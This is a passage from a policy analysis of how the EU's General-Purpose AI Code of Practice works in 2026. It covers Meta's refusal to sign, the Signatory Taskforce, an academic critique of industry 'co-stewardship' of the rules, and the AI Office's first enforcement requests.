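Google's doubts probably had more influence than Meta's, because a threat not to sign gains concessions only if the company might sign once it gets them. Google was still undecided in July and then signed. Developers' reluctance may have won them a softer text, and the chairs may still have stopped short of anything Meta would accept. Nobody has published evidence from inside the AI Office or the chairs' group showing how much the fear of refusals influenced the drafting.

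Although Meta refused to sign the General-Purpose AI Code, in July 2026 it signed another EU code, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which covers labels and machine-readable marks on images, video, audio and text. The first list of signatories includes more than 180 organisations. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, presents the decision as a continuation of the company's own labelling work and warns that too many labels could overwhelm people and make regulation more complex. Google signed four days before Meta's announcement and gave a similar warning.

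PPC Land points out that a company can accept one code and reject the other without contradicting itself. The content code commits Meta to watermarking its systems' output and offering a free detection tool. It does not require the company to justify a model's release to a regulator or let outsiders test the model first. This makes it a little more likely that Meta objected to the substance of the general-purpose Code, not merely to signing an EU code.

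### What signing brings now

The European Commission promised signatories a lenient first year, which is now over. They still have a simpler way to demonstrate compliance, and the regulator still focuses its oversight of them on whether they follow the Code. The Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed and are carrying out the Code's measures on systemic risk. The AI Office has held technical discussions with developers since 2025 and calls these its "first tool of choice" for assessing compliance, including after its enforcement powers began.

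Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, found the AI Office's approach before August 2026 "very cooperative". In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he describes the office as since expecting companies either to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Strictly, a non-signatory must comply with the Act, not the chapters. This wording from a practitioner suggests how far the Code has become the ordinary standard for companies that never agreed to it.

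### The Signatory Taskforce

Signatories also gained their own forum, the Signatory Taskforce, which is meant to help companies apply the Code consistently. The AI Office chairs the taskforce, which first met on 30 January 2026. The Office announced it on 2 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Only signatories can join, and most have, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*.

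The Taskforce cannot amend the Code, but it could influence how the many passages that need interpretation are read. It discussed copyright on 13 March and again at its fourth meeting, on 17 July, when members talked about how open companies should be about their web crawling and how they handle rights holders' opt-outs. CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* adds that the AI Office raised the use of data on how people interact with models in practice. Such data could complement the tests that companies run before release.

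The Code leaves choices open on both subjects. For example, crawlers must respect opt-out signals that are widely adopted and technically workable, but someone has to decide which signals qualify. If signatories and the AI Office agree on a narrow interpretation in the Taskforce, a photographer who uses some other signal will lose protection under the Code without having taken part in the discussion. There is no public evidence that this has happened, or that the Office has changed an interpretation because a company asked.

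Meta gave up a seat by refusing to sign. Rights holders, civil society groups, independent evaluators and companies that build products on others' models also have no seat, although they could join the working groups during the drafting, limited as those were.

Some of them have other ways to reach the AI Office. The Act's Advisory Forum has both commercial and non-commercial members. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the Forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe one of its two co-chairs. CDT had been among the more persistent critics of the drafts. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts also advises the Office. But the Forum deals with the whole Act and is considering AI companions and AI agents as topics for its own work, while only the signatories have a forum dedicated to what the Code means day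 to day.

### Are companies "co-stewards" of the rules?

In August 2026, Oleart and Flores Moleón argued in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* that large technology companies have become "co-stewards of regulation". They mean that the EU now shares the work of governing AI with the companies it regulates, above all in managing systemic risk.

They compared three texts: the ethics guidelines that an EU expert group published in 2019, the AI Act of 2024 and the Code. They read each closely and coded passages under eight headings:

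- the future that the text presents as desirable
- geopolitics
- the values used to justify intervention
- the actors responsible for governing AI
- whether AI is a problem or a solution
- the policy areas linked to AI
- the types of risk
- the job that AI is expected to do

The headings come from the theory of "sociotechnical imaginaries", which are shared visions of a good future that science and technology would bring about. The two researchers also looked for patterns they had not expected from the theory.

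Oleart and Flores Moleón found a shift from ethics in the 2019 guidelines towards procedure in the Code. The guidelines treated trustworthy AI as a matter for continuing public debate involving citizens, civil society and companies. Under the Code, the developer writes the risk framework, sets the criteria for acceptable risk and appoints the executives in charge. The AI Office supervises, and trust comes from documents that officials can check. The Code also leaves out AI's environmental impact and the people who label its training data. Oleart and Flores Moleón consider both omissions serious.

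Much of this describes the Code accurately, since companies do write their own thresholds and the AI Office does depend on what they tell it. The two researchers have weaker support for their claims about companies' influence over the text. They mention that companies help design codes and have privileged access to regulators, but coding a final text cannot reveal either, and for that they rely on earlier research about lobbying. They did not compare the Code's drafts, the written comments or the companies' position papers, so their method could not show who asked for a provision or what a company tried and failed to remove.

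The study also has difficulty separating developers' influence from what the law already required. The Code makes developers responsible for managing risk because Article 55 puts that duty on them, so even a code written entirely by Meta's opponents would have done the same. The study concentrates on who carries out each task and therefore gives little attention to external evaluation, where the Code took discretion away from companies against their wishes.

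"Co-stewards" describes the Taskforce better than the drafting, because companies in the Taskforce discuss with the regulator how to apply the rules that bind them. Oleart and Flores Moleón do not examine the Taskforce. An analysis of its minutes and later guidance would test their claim more directly than another reading of the Code.

### The first requests for information

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models by demanding documents, obtaining access to models, ordering companies to reduce risks and imposing fines. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the office also opened a secure channel where people who work with developers can report possible violations. The chairs had recommended such a channel in July 2025.

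The EU sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The requests followed a series of hacking incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

Virkkunen described the requests to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) without naming any recipients. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. The Commission also required some developers of the most advanced models to answer safety questions about how they protected their models against theft by humans or AI, how they monitored use after release, how much access they gave outside evaluators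 and what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations.

External evaluation is the clearest case of a measure in the Code that goes beyond the Act, yet the Commission asks about it when it enforces the Act. Companies that did not sign the Code therefore also have to address it, though they can give a different answer from signatories.

It is harder to tell whether non-signatories have received tougher treatment. More than 30 companies received requests, which exceeds the highest count of signatories, so some recipients must not have signed. Virkkunen said the safety questions did not go to every developer because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. Signatories were more likely to have had that contact, but she did not say that the Commission chose recipients by whether they had signed. Whether a company received the copyright questions depended on what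 it had published or answered, so signatories could receive them too.

The Commission has continued to question companies that signed the code. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories, for more details about their safety incidents. Uuk reports that it asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

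The same month, The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French group CeSIA urged EU leaders in an open letter to go further. Two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell joined them. They asked the Commission to follow up its requests with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines or the removal of models from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what companies report about their computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations. This request is a more practical version of Oleart and Flores Moleón's concern about dependence on the companies. By early December no fine against a model developer had become public.

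### Meta outside the Code

Meta's exact standing with the AI Office is not public. Euractiv asked Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral whether they had received a request, and none immediately answered. Meta is an obvious candidate for one because it did not sign the code and its models had featured in the recent incidents. The Commission has announced no proceedings against Meta over its general-purpose models, and Meta has not published a gap analysis or any other account of how it meets Article 55.

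The Digital Omnibus has given the AI Office more power over Meta's AI systems. Since the summer of 2026, the Commission alone has supervised AI systems that a company builds on its own models, as well as AI features in the largest online platforms. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) lists Facebook and Instagram among the services affected. Under draft procedural rules from October, the Commission would have five years to impose a fine. Certain investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. These rules concern finished AI systems, not the models underneath them, so they do not depend on whether a company signed the Code. They mean that Meta deals with the same regulator for both its systems and its models.

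Before the Omnibus, the Commission could give the Code general validity without anyone's signature. It is unclear whether it still has that power. The known change to the article on codes of practice concerns who assesses whether a code is adequate. Buza and Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, do not mention general validity in their summary of the amendments, which suggests but does not prove that the power remains. The Commission has not used it, and Meta still refuses to sign.
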